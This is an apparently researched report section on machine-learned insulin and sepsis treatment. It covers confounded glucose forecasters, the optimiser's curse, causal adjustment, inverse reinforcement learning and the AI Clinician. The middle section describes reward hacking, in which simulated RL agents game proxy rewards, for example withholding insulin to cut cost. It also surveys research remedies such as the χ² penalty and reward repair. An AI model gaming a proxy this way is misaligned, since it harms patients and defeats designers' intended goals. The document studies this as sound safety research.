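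| DLinear (linear) | No response | No response | 5.03 | 3.90 |
| Control-IQ's plan, unchanged | – | – | 3.04 | 3.90 |
| Best single plan in hindsight | – | – | 0.79 | 1.15 |

Six of the seven forecasters got the direction of basal effects right in fewer than 10% of cases. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these models had learned a consistent relationship with the wrong sign. The seventh, DLinear, uses only past glucose, so it predicts the same glucose curve for every plan.

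Every forecaster also chose worse basal plans than Control-IQ's own. Holding glucose at 160 mg/dL for four hours, instead of at the function's ideal of 112, gives a regret of about 4.5. In 38 of the 80 episodes, the best plan was the highest basal rate available. ARIMAX switched basal insulin off in 36 of those 38, and the GRU, a small neural network, did so in 35. DLinear switched it off in all 80 episodes, because its forecasts were tied and the tie-breaking rule favoured the lowest rate.

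The forecasters did better with boluses. The best of them matched the ideal plan in 31.25% of episodes, compared with about 7% for a random guess among fourteen options. But ARIMAX, which predicted the direction of bolus effects best, matched it in only 6.25% of episodes and had almost the same regret as adding no bolus. This is probably because the table gives direction only at four hours, while the choice depends on the whole curve. At 30, 60 and 120 minutes, ARIMAX got the direction of bolus effects right in less than 15% of cases.

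### How insulin came to predict higher glucose

In the simulated records used to train the forecasters, more basal insulin was correlated with higher glucose afterwards (0.451). When Namazi and Shakeri changed the basal rate themselves, more insulin was correlated with lower glucose (−0.931). Each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher in the records, but 11.5 mg/dL lower when they controlled the dose. For each extra unit of bolus insulin, glucose was 7.5 mg/dL higher in the records and 3.3 mg/dL lower when they controlled the dose. The misleading slope in the records is almost six times as steep as the true one for basal insulin and a little over twice as steep for boluses, which may help explain why the basal results were worse.

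The forecasters' inputs made this mistake easy. They included past glucose, past insulin and the insulin plan for the next four hours, but not meals. In the records, Control-IQ had set that plan as the hours went by, so extra basal insulin in the third hour often meant that glucose had risen in the second. A forecaster given the whole plan in advance can use late insulin to predict an earlier rise, but this stops being reliable when someone changes the plan.

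Schürch and colleagues' forecast for hospital insulin has the same problem if fitted directly, because the treatment is a full day of doses, including those given to correct high glucose that same day. Their autoregressive version, which works hour by hour, could avoid this problem if it lets each dose affect only later glucose.

ARIMAX also forecasts one step at a time, but it made the largest errors of all in predicting basal effects. A meal missing from the inputs raises glucose soon after a bolus, so a model fitted to the records may attribute the rise to the insulin. The same pattern could explain why most forecasters got bolus effects wrong in the first two hours and right by the fourth, when the insulin's effect usually outweighs the meal's. Namazi and Shakeri think the models learned the association between insulin and high glucose as a shortcut, but they note that the correlations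 don't establish a single cause or show that any type of model can't learn the true effect.

A separate test on records from four clinical trials suggests that forecasts for real patients are also weaker around insulin doses. Namazi and Shakeri set each model's alarm to give about two false alarms a day and counted the lows it predicted at least 15 minutes ahead. On average, the models caught 49.5% of lows that began within 30 minutes after a bolus and 67.6% of other lows. The share caught was lower after a bolus in all 32 combinations of model and trial, though in 13 the difference could have been due to chance. Part of the gap comes from the 15-minute requirement, since a warning for a low that begins ten minutes after a bolus would have to come before the bolus.

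### What the ideal plan was ideal for

The forecasters and the simulator used the same risk function, so regret in this test measures prediction error, not disagreement about values. The risk function can still be a poor guide to which plan is best for the patient. Namazi and Shakeri scored only four hours and added no penalty for insulin still active at the end, which they say may favour large doses. The match rates support this suspicion, because the best single basal plan in hindsight was four times the usual rate, and it matched the ideal plan in 47.5% of episodes. Few doctors would quadruple a patient's basal rate that often, and Namazi and Shakeri warn against reading the results as dosing advice or as evidence that Control-IQ gives too little insulin.

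They checked whether the extreme plans were causing the regret by limiting the choice to at most twice the usual basal rate, or twice the average added bolus. Basal regret fell to between 2.96 and 3.54, but keeping Control-IQ's plan unchanged had a regret of only 1.55. The forecasters therefore did worse than the existing controller even when limited to moderate changes.

The simulator's ideal plan also requires knowing every future meal, which is impossible for a real controller. Some regret is therefore unavoidable, so comparing a plan's regret with that of Control-IQ's plan is more informative than comparing it with zero. The forecasters produced single curves rather than many possible ones, so the test covers a simpler rule than expected utility. Generating many curves would add information about risk, but if they all move the wrong way when the dose changes, averaging their scores won't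 correct the choice. The reversal is convincing evidence of a problem because six quite different models showed it, but how much harm it would do in real patients is much less certain.

### Doses that the records do not contain

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure even though the model had meal records. Its 10 simulated adults calculated each mealtime bolus with a standard formula, dividing the carbohydrates in the meal by a personal ratio and adding a correction when glucose was above 150 mg/dL. Errors of up to 20% in estimating carbohydrates made the doses vary a little, but large meals still nearly always came with large boluses, so the data contained few examples from which a model could learn the effect of either alone.

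They compared two forecasters. One was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trained separately for each patient. The other came from Loop, an open-source program that people with diabetes use to automate their insulin pumps, and it applied separate rules for the effects of insulin and carbohydrates. To choose a dose after a meal, the system drew 50 boluses at random between zero and a high maximum, forecast four hours of glucose for each, and chose the bolus whose forecast had the lowest Magni risk.

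| | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 30 minutes under the standard formula (mg/dL) | 11.57 | 18.46 |
| Error at 4 hours, meal and dose combinations like those in training | 22.73 | 48.69 |
| Error at 4 hours, other combinations | 62.83 | 50.40 |
| Time in range when choosing doses | 77.14% | 86.20% |
| Average Magni risk when choosing doses | 7.36 | 4.95 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight. The LSTM looks clearly better on ordinary test data. It chose worse doses because the search included combinations absent from its training data, such as a large bolus after a small meal. When Lee and colleagues gave it insulin without a meal, or a meal without insulin, it often predicted too small an effect or one in the wrong direction. The comparison slightly favors Loop, because the simulator is itself a physiological model and suits a forecaster with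 physiological rules. Lee and colleagues expect learned models to outperform rules once researchers train them to separate the effects of insulin and meals, and they don't claim that rules are better than machine learning in general.

Schürch and colleagues' joint approach draws candidate treatments from past practice instead of searching all possible ones. This would remove most of the unfamiliar combinations, and the LSTM's error on familiar ones was less than half of Loop's in these tests. But it would also remove most of the choice, because if every patient follows the same formula, the only plausible doses are those the formula gives, plus or minus errors in counting carbohydrates. The system would then do little more than copy past doses.

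Sampling plausible treatments also doesn't correct for confounding. Both doses in the steroid example are common, so the system would draw both as candidates, compare 160 with 180 mg/dL, and choose the wrong dose.

### The optimiser's curse

Even a forecaster with no systematic bias tends to overrate the treatment it recommends. Suppose a system estimates the expected utility of several doses, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The highest estimate is probably too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the optimiser's curse.

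If all the doses are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's error is the largest error in the set. It averages about 1.5 standard deviations among 10 doses and 2.5 among 100. With a standard deviation of 0.05 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the winner's utility is overestimated on average by about 0.08 among 10 doses and 0.13 among 100. Both overestimates are larger than the 0.04 difference between the two basal doses in the first invented table.

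*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the effect from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages. Applied to doses, it means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates:

average of max(estimates) ≥ max(average estimates)

The right-hand side is the true utility of the best dose if the estimates are unbiased. Overfitting has a related cause, because a model that fits its training data best has usually fitted some of the noise too.

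Independent errors are close to a worst case for the curse. One model usually makes similar errors for 18 units and 20 units, and an error that raises every dose's score equally doesn't change their ranking. The curse is therefore likely milder among neighbouring doses than among very different treatments. It also explains little of the basal failure in Namazi and Shakeri's test, where the models made the same mistake in episode after episode.

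Overrating the winner and choosing the wrong treatment are separate problems, as *Valuing Winners* points out. If the doses are all equally good, the patient loses nothing from the choice, even though the predicted benefit is false. The choice gets worse when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose a standard dose has a known expected utility of 0.90, and ten rarely used doses each have a true value of 0.80. The estimates for those ten have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. At least one of the ten will look better than the standard dose 82% of the time, and the patient then loses 0.10 in expected utility.

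Generating more trajectories per dose doesn't correct such errors. Drawing candidate doses from past practice helps somewhat, because the training data usually include more patients on common doses, and the candidates include fewer unfamiliar doses whose benefit the model could overestimate by chance.

### Correcting the effect of the dose

Methods for causal adjustment over time are designed to estimate *p*(*y* | do(*x*), *c*) from ordinary records. Propensity weighting gives each patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the dose they received. In the steroid example, 20 of the 100 patients on the steroid got 10 units, so each counts five times. The 80 patients who got 10 units without being on the steroid count 1.25 times each, and the weighted average is 190 mg/dL, the correct value. G-computation simulates the patient step by step, replacing the clinician's recorded dose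 with the proposed one and updating later measurements in response. Adversarial balancing trains a neural network to summarise each patient's history while revealing as little as possible about which treatment the patient got.

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues cite all three as ways of handling confounders that change over time, but none of Namazi and Shakeri's seven forecasters uses any of them. All three need the confounders to be in the records. If nobody recorded the steroid, every patient on a given dose would get the same weight, and the comparison would stay at 160 against 180. The methods also need enough similar patients at each dose. A patient who had a 1% chance of receiving their dose is counted 100 times, so a few unusual patients can determine the estimate.

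A forecaster with physiology built in relies less on the records. In *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables*, Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens (2023) note that glucose readings arrive every few minutes but meals and boluses only a few times a day, so a network can predict well while almost ignoring meals and boluses. Their network models the effect of these rare inputs separately and uses medical knowledge to restrict that effect. On simulated patients, its error was 13.07 mg/dL, compared with 14.14 for the alternatives, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. This modest gain in forecasting doesn't show whether the network would choose better doses. In 2024 the same group published work on "control-ready" forecasters, which Namazi and Shakeri cite as a reason to test models on changed doses.

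The interventional flow matching of Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues uses a lighter constraint. Their model turns random noise into a glucose value through a series of small steps. Training penalizes any step that raises glucose in response to insulin, lowers it in response to carbohydrates, or responds to either by an implausible amount. It also penalizes a zero response, so the model can't avoid the penalty by ignoring insulin.

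The model was tested on 100 virtual adults, predicting two hours ahead. The direction score measures whether predictions move the right way when the dose changes, and the ranking score measures whether larger doses have larger predicted effects. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Error at 2 hours (mg/dL) | Direction | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching without the penalty | 18.30 | 0.478 | 0.002 |
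| Flow matching with the penalty | 23.40–24.90 | 0.936–0.938 | 0.914–0.918 |
| LSTM trained to rank doses | 13.11 | 0.899 | 0.803 |
| BNODE, a hybrid with physiological equations | 20.91 | 0.941 | 0.894 |

The penalty nearly doubled the direction score but raised forecasting error by 28–36%. A team that chose between the two flow-matching versions by forecasting error alone would pick the one that more often gets the direction of insulin's effect wrong. The LSTM result suggests that a model can forecast well and mostly predict the right direction when training also rewards ranking doses correctly. Physiological equations did not guarantee accurate responses to insulin. The hybrid model responded weakly, and a model based on the established Hovorka equations scored at most 0.762 for direction in the highlighted settings.

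The direction scores are high partly because training penalised wrong directions, which the test then counted. The scores also don't measure how close the size of each predicted effect is to the simulator's. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL and each unit of insulin will lower it by 40. A model that predicts a fall of 20 per unit gets the direction and the ranking right, but it would recommend 4 units to reach 120, which would actually lower the patient's glucose to 40. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues use the same limits on insulin's effect for every patient and say the penalty doesn't guarantee causal validity. Their model forecasts outcomes but doesn't choose doses, and they haven't tested it on real patients.

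### Pessimism about uncertain doses

Another remedy keeps the same forecast but changes how the system compares doses. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) studies how to choose among options whose values are measured with random error. Always choosing the option with the highest measured value can do worse than the best possible rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the errors average zero. The paper's proposed rule subtracts an amount from each measurement based on how noisy it is, then chooses the option with the highest result.

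Subtracting 0.15 from each estimate for the ten rarely used doses above cuts the chance of choosing one of them from 82% to 6%. But it also makes the system more likely to pass over a rare dose that really is better. If a single rare dose has a true utility of 0.95, the system would choose it over the standard dose 69% of the time without the subtraction and only 16% of the time with it. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how often rare doses are better, which the records may not show. Thomas and colleagues' high-confidence test for added lows is similarly pessimistic.

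Designers can also confuse this kind of pessimism with a penalty on low glucose, because both tend to produce smaller doses. A penalty for uncertainty should shrink as the training data include more patients on a dose. If designers instead build that caution into the utility of low glucose, it will remain after the forecast improves, and patients will keep getting too little insulin.

Pessimism works only when the system can identify which forecasts are unreliable. With data from a million patients like those in the steroid example, a model that omits the steroid would estimate the 20 mg/dL difference between the doses very precisely. There would be almost no statistical uncertainty to subtract, so the system would still choose 10 units.

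## Tests in simulated patients: when the utility is only a stand-in for the patient's health

The forecasters that chose bad doses in the previous tests used the right score but were wrong about the effects of insulin. AI safety researchers have used the same family of simulators to study the reverse case, where a system learns what insulin does but maximises the wrong score. In the best-known version, the score rises as the treatment gets less expensive, and the system saves money by giving less insulin than the patient needs. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means doing well on a stand-in for the designers' goal but badly on the goal itself.

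### A virtual patient and nine flawed scores

The simulated patient has type 1 diabetes, eats meals and wears a glucose sensor with some random error. Every five minutes, a program called an agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. The agent learns by *reinforcement learning*: it tries doses, receives a score called a reward after each step, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns readings and past doses into a new dose, to raise the total reward. In this report's terms, that total is the utility of the trajectory. Because the agent sets the doses itself during training, clinicians' habits can't confound what it learns about insulin. If a well-trained agent harms the patient, the likely cause is the reward.

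Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, brought this simulator into research on reward hacking, along with simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and an Atari game. They wrote nine proxy rewards and sorted the ways a proxy can go wrong into three types. The table's insulin examples apply these types to scores from earlier sections and to the cost score.

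| Type | What is wrong | Traffic example | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right concerns have the wrong relative weights | Too small a penalty for hard acceleration | Time in range, which counts 30 mg/dL as no worse than 181 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the goal | Average speed in place of commuting time | Cost of treatment in place of health |
| Scope | The score covers too little time or space | Speed on highways only | A two-hour window that misses a low in the fourth hour |

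Pan and colleagues then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the traffic simulation, small networks let a car merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed of all the cars but left its passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. As the networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four cases and gradually in the fifth, glucose. They also found harm from longer training, finer control and better observations, which they tested in the other simulations.

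The glucose experiment used a measure of health, based on the Kovatchev risk function, as the proxy for a true goal of minimizing cost. The true reward represented a patient with little money who wants the cheapest treatment, counting insulin at $0.32 a unit and emergency visits for low glucose at $1,350 each. Larger networks lowered the risk of low glucose but gave so much more insulin that the total cost rose. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, so the larger networks must have given more than that in extra insulin for each visit they prevented. Many doctors would call this better care at a higher price, and it counts as reward hacking only if one accepts that the patient's bill was the true goal.

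### A correlation that holds under ordinary care

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reverse the roles in their glucose experiment, where the proxy reward favours low cost and the true reward is a standard measure of health risk. They define reward hacking by comparison with a *reference policy*, an existing way of choosing doses. In this experiment, the reference policy is a neural network that imitates an automatic controller, which sets insulin based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing.

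Their definition has two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that occur under the reference policy:

*r* = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation], with *r* above 0

Under this definition, the policy that maximises the proxy must also earn less true reward than the reference policy. This comparison with existing care separates harmful policies from mediocre ones. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that nobody would adopt in good faith, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. An earlier definition by other researchers required proxies to be impossible to hack, but only rescaled copies of the true reward met it.

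An invented example shows how cost can correlate with health and still be a disastrous goal. Under the reference policy, the patient spends a third of the time in each of the first three rows.

| | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin per hour | Cost per hour | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 112 | 1 unit | $0.32 | 2.2 |
| Reference policy | 180 | 2 units | $0.64 | 3.1 |
| Reference policy | 250 | 3 units | $0.96 | 15.7 |
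| No insulin | 400 | 0 units | $0.00 | 50.3 |

The controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so patients are healthier in the hours when insulin costs less. The correlation between low cost and low risk is 0.89. Yet an agent that minimises cost gives no insulin, and the average risk rises from 7.0 to 50.3. The correlation no longer holds because the agent moves the patient to a state that the controller never produced, where low cost means the patient is untreated. Adding the cost of emergency visits for low glucose wouldn't help, because a patient without insulin has no such visits. In the previous section, the same pattern of giving more insulin at high glucose led forecasting models to predict that insulin raises glucose.

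A learned utility has the same weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward under the reference policy, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9. More data from ordinary care can push the correlation close to 1 without improving the scores for situations that ordinary care avoids. If a hospital validates a utility by showing that high scores went with good outcomes in past patients, it has tested the utility as a summary of past care, but not whether a system can safely maximise it.

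### Staying close to the reference policy

If the harm comes from unfamiliar situations, a penalty for entering them should limit it. Laidlaw and colleagues have the agent maximise

proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where χ² measures how far the new policy shifts the time the patient spends in each situation:

χ² = sum over situations of (new share − reference share)² / reference share

A "situation" here is a combination of what the agent observes and the dose it gives. The weight λ is the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so a weaker correlation leads to a heavier penalty. The factor √(1 − *r*²) is 0.87 when *r* is 0.5, 0.44 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.14 when *r* is 0.99.

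This penalty comes from a theorem that limits how badly the new policy can do:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

with each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy. In the invented example, suppose a new policy keeps glucose at 112 for half of the time and at 180 and 250 for a quarter each. The proxy gain is 0.31 and χ² is 0.125, so the true gain is at least 0.17 standard deviations, or 1.0 point of Magni risk. The actual gain is 1.2 points. The policy of giving no insulin has an infinite χ², because its situation has a reference share of zero, so the penalty rules it out.

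To use the theorem, designers need an estimate of *r*, which they can't calculate without some measurement of the true reward. Staying close to the reference policy also preserves its faults. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero. The penalised agent then does best by leaving treatment unchanged.

Developers of language models already use a simpler penalty, which compares the model's choices with those of an earlier version and ignores their consequences. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one scored response, but they differ for insulin because the agent makes 288 decisions a day and their effects accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, yet takes glucose far outside the healthy range. They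 prove that a penalty on actions alone isn't guaranteed to prevent such harm. Pan and colleagues had proposed detecting suspicious policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested this only in the traffic and COVID simulations, and each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Schürch and colleagues' joint approach, which draws candidate treatments from past practice, also restricts doses but not their outcomes. If its utility rewarded low cost, it would choose the cheapest plausible treatment each day. As glucose rose, the candidates would include larger doses, but the smallest candidate would still have the highest utility.

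The table gives the glucose results as the median of five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Cost proxy, better of two penalties on doses alone | −73.4 |
| Cost proxy, χ² penalty on situations and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the health risk score was eight times as bad as under the reference policy. With the χ² penalty, the agent achieved 86% of the improvement produced by training on the true reward, even though it still learned from cost. This is probably because the less expensive hours in ordinary care tend to be the healthy ones, so an agent that stays within ordinary care can save money by controlling glucose. Penalties on doses alone prevented the large increase in health risk but brought no improvement.

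These figures are for each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A hospital that could measure the true reward well enough to do this would have less need for a proxy.

### A proxy chosen because it fails

The eightfold loss is weak evidence of how often clinical utilities fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose a proxy that conflicts with health and adjusted the training settings so that training without a penalty would produce reward hacking. That is a reasonable way to test remedies, since a remedy can't be evaluated where nothing goes wrong. But estimating a failure rate would require a sample of the utilities that clinicians might adopt, and few clinicians would propose minimising the cost of insulin. Even among Pan and colleagues' nine deliberately flawed proxies, four did not reduce the true reward.

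Milder failures are more plausible in practice. In the earlier comparison of nine scoring rules, time in range, which nobody designed to fail, led to far more lows than a rule that penalised them heavily.

The "true" reward in these experiments is also a formula, and a formula based on glucose alone can miss dangers such as ketoacidosis. The simulations can therefore show the damage from replacing the "true" formula with another, but they can't reveal errors in the "true" formula itself.

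### Guarding against many possible true rewards

Three more recent methods try to make proxies safer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, consider every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent in effect maximises

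*r* × (average proxy) − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (average proxy)²)

This closely resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' objective but gives a tighter guarantee. For the new policy in the invented example, the guaranteed gain rises from 1.0 points of risk to 1.2, which is the actual gain.

In the glucose test, which used expected cost as the proxy and Magni risk as the true measure, they chose an *r* of 0.9 based on the worst-case result, because designers wouldn't know the true reward. Their policy did better in the worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but its true reward was only competitive. So the method gives some protection if the right measure of health is a different one, but it showed no clear gain on the measure used in the experiment.

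The insurance also depends on recognising unfamiliar situations, so a second neural network estimates how much more often each situation occurs under the new policy than under the reference policy. In the glucose simulation, this network detected no situations outside the range seen under the reference policy, for any of the policies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare events, which matter most for severe lows. They also have a version that uses a list of known features of the true reward, but they left it out for glucose, partly because it is difficult to choose the right health features without knowing what clinicians intend.

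### Discounting rewards that seem uncertain

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, April 2026) reduces a reward's influence where it looks unreliable. The method trains several models to estimate each action's long-term value, collects several ratings of the action's reward, and gives the reward less weight when the models or the raters disagree among themselves. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots rather than glucose control, and the raters were computer programs.

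The method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more uncertainty. Insulin cost is an exception. The price per unit is known exactly, so raters who report the cost of a day without insulin would all give the same answer, and there would be no disagreement for the method to discount. If raters judged health instead, they might also agree, but their average rating would then correct the proxy without any discount.

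### Correcting the proxy with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which appeared in October 2025, keep the proxy and learn what to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy + correction

They train an agent on the current reward, then generate trajectories from that agent and from a reference policy. Someone compares pairs of trajectories, one from each source, and says which is better. A neural network fits the correction to the answers, and the cycle repeats. The fit assumes that the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

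1 / (1 + exp(−(total reward of A − total reward of B)))

so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A day on 40 units of insulin costs $12.80 at the earlier price, and a day on none costs nothing, so a pure cost proxy scores the day without insulin 12.8 points higher. If the answers favour the day with insulin, the correction has to reverse that difference, either by raising the treated day's score or by lowering the untreated day's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve outcomes that the proxy scores too high. They also prefer to keep the correction small for pairs the proxy already ranks correctly, and they relax both preferences as training continues.

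The glucose test doesn't fit their reasoning well, since the cost proxy underrates healthy treatment. Their method still beat the reference policy and every rival method they tried, including the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues had found to work best. They averaged the results over three training runs and reported them on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.

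When an agent kept training on the repaired glucose reward for longer than it had during the repair, its true reward eventually fell. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and COVID simulations. One likely explanation is that the comparisons had corrected only the kinds of trajectory that appeared in them, and with further training the agent found kinds they had not corrected.

A program made all the comparisons, using the true reward with some random error, because asking experts would have cost too much. Each glucose trajectory had 5,760 steps, or 20 days of readings every five minutes. A clinician comparing two such records could easily miss a severe low at 3 a.m. that the program would have counted. Random mistakes like this tend to average out over many comparisons. But if most clinicians overlooked the same lows, the correction learned from their answers would also fail to account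 for them.

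## Evidence from hospital records: utilities inferred from what clinicians did

Asking clinicians to compare thousands of glucose records is expensive, but hospitals already have records of millions of treatment decisions. If a doctor keeps accepting high glucose to avoid lows, her choices are evidence of how bad she thinks a low is. Researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to recover a utility from such choices.

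### Working backwards from doses to a utility

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the procedure in the earlier sections, which looked for the best dose under a given utility. It takes the doses clinicians gave and looks for a utility that would make them the best choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

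In the first invented table, 15 units led to 8 fewer lows and 20 more highs per 100 nights than 20 units did. If a high night is 1 point worse than a night in range and a low night is *w* points worse, where *w* is unknown, the smaller dose is better by an average of 0.08*w* − 0.20 points per night.

If the doctor chose 15 units, and she always picks the dose with the smaller expected loss, then *w* is at least 2.5, the break-even ratio found earlier. Suppose she then gives another patient the larger of two doses, which prevents 60 highs in 100 nights but adds 10 lows. She would do this only if *w* is at most 6. Together, the two decisions put *w* between 2.5 and 6, and more decisions could narrow the range further.

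Real doctors are less consistent. Suppose doctors gave 15 units on 70 of 100 nights like the first one. Most current methods allow for this by assuming that people usually choose the better option and make random mistakes, more often when the options are close:

probability of 15 units = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (0.08*w* − 0.20)))

The inner bracket is the advantage of the smaller dose, and *β* measures how reliably doctors act on it. If *β* is 10, *w* is about 3.6, and if *β* is 2, *w* is about 7.8. Doctors' choices for patients with other risks can determine both *β* and *w*, but only if doctors' mistakes are random.

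### Why behaviour alone does not determine the utility

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because the zero point and unit of a utility are arbitrary. A utility that assigns zero to every outcome is more of a problem. It makes every dose optimal, so it fits any record, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Algorithms need an extra rule to exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that more records can't solve. They split behaviour into a reward, which is what a person wants, and a *planner*, which is the rule, biases included, that turns what she wants into what she does. Any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A doctor who gives 15 units every night may value outcomes sensibly and choose well, may be indifferent to outcomes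 and give 15 units from habit, or may hold exactly the opposite of sensible values and always choose the worst dose by those values. All three explanations predict the same dose for every patient.

Another account that always fits the doctor's choices gives a reward of 1 to whatever she did and 0 to everything else. A system that maximises this reward copies her, so it is equivalent to the direct approach.

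Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. "She gives 15 units from habit" is simpler than any realistic account of a person's values and biases, and the account with opposite values is about as simple as the true one, since it only reverses two signs. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable measure of simplicity, and they call the key results semi-formal. They conclude that researchers have to assume something about people's values or rationality that they can't learn from behaviour.

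The important assumption in inferring utilities from hospital records is how much of a low dose reflects the doctor's values and how much reflects habit, error or a shortage of staff. Sensible people can read the same chart and disagree about that, even if they all agree that the doctor did not want to harm the patient.

### How past undertreatment becomes a preference for undertreatment

Suppose patients on a ward take 10 units of basal insulin. Raising the dose to 14 would cut nights with high glucose from 60% to 20% and increase nights with low glucose from 1% to 3%. The larger dose is better unless a low is more than 20 times as bad as a high. If asked, the doctors would say a low is five times as bad. But the night shift has too few nurses to check glucose at 3 a.m., so the doctors leave the dose at 10 units on 90% of nights.

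With *β* at 10, the method above estimates that a low is 31 times as bad as a high. A hospital with plenty of night nurses then installs a system that uses this utility. For one of its patients, the larger dose would prevent 75 highs but cause 3 extra lows over 100 nights. The break-even ratio is 25, which is below 31, so the system recommends the smaller dose, although the larger one is clearly better by the values of the doctors who supplied the data. If doctors follow such advice and keep the smaller dose on 98% of nights like those on the first ward, refitting the utility to the new records raises the ratio to 39.

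The doctors on the first ward may have been right, since an unnoticed low lasts longer and does more damage. If so, the number 31 partly reflects staffing and shouldn't be applied to another ward. The doctors may also have expected more lows than the model did. If they believed that 14 units would add 10 lows in 100 nights instead of 2, keeping the smaller dose was correct at a ratio of five. The method assumes they shared the model's forecast, so it attributes their pessimism to their values and infers the wrong utility. Confounding can cause the same error, for instance when a doctor saw the patient vomit but nobody recorded it.

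Random mistakes would mostly average out over many nights, but the staffing shortage pushes every decision in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that methods that assume random mistakes give wrong results when the same mistake repeats. The error can also favour too much insulin, because the same method would infer tolerance of severe lows from the hospital staff's failure to change basal doses after overnight lows.

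### The AI Clinician and its survival reward

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become the standard test case for learning treatment from hospital records. It plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Doctors keep patients' blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but they still debate the right balance between the two.

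*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known system, the AI Clinician. It sorts each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It estimates from past records how often patients given each combination moved from one state to another, then calculates which choices lead to the highest expected reward.

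That reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and it was not inferred from clinicians' behaviour. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend this choice by citing trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but ultimately worsened survival. Survival is much closer to what patients care about than any of these measures. But the reward is the same for all survivors, whether they go home well or leave on permanent dialysis, and the system gets one piece of feedback for a long series of decisions.

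Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their own version of the AI Clinician from the records of 5,366 patients. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their system advised no treatment. They partly blame the reward, which gives no credit for restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answer that one patient in a different model proves nothing about theirs. They also object that Jeter and colleagues included only patients who received both drugs, which leaves out the hard decision of whether to start one.

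The objection to a single example is fair. But if the AI Clinician did neglect low blood pressure, the survival reward was probably not the cause. A system rewarded for survival that correctly predicted the effects of untreated low blood pressure would treat it whenever treatment improved survival. Failing to do so is a prediction error, and rewarding normal blood pressure, a proxy for survival, would hide that error.

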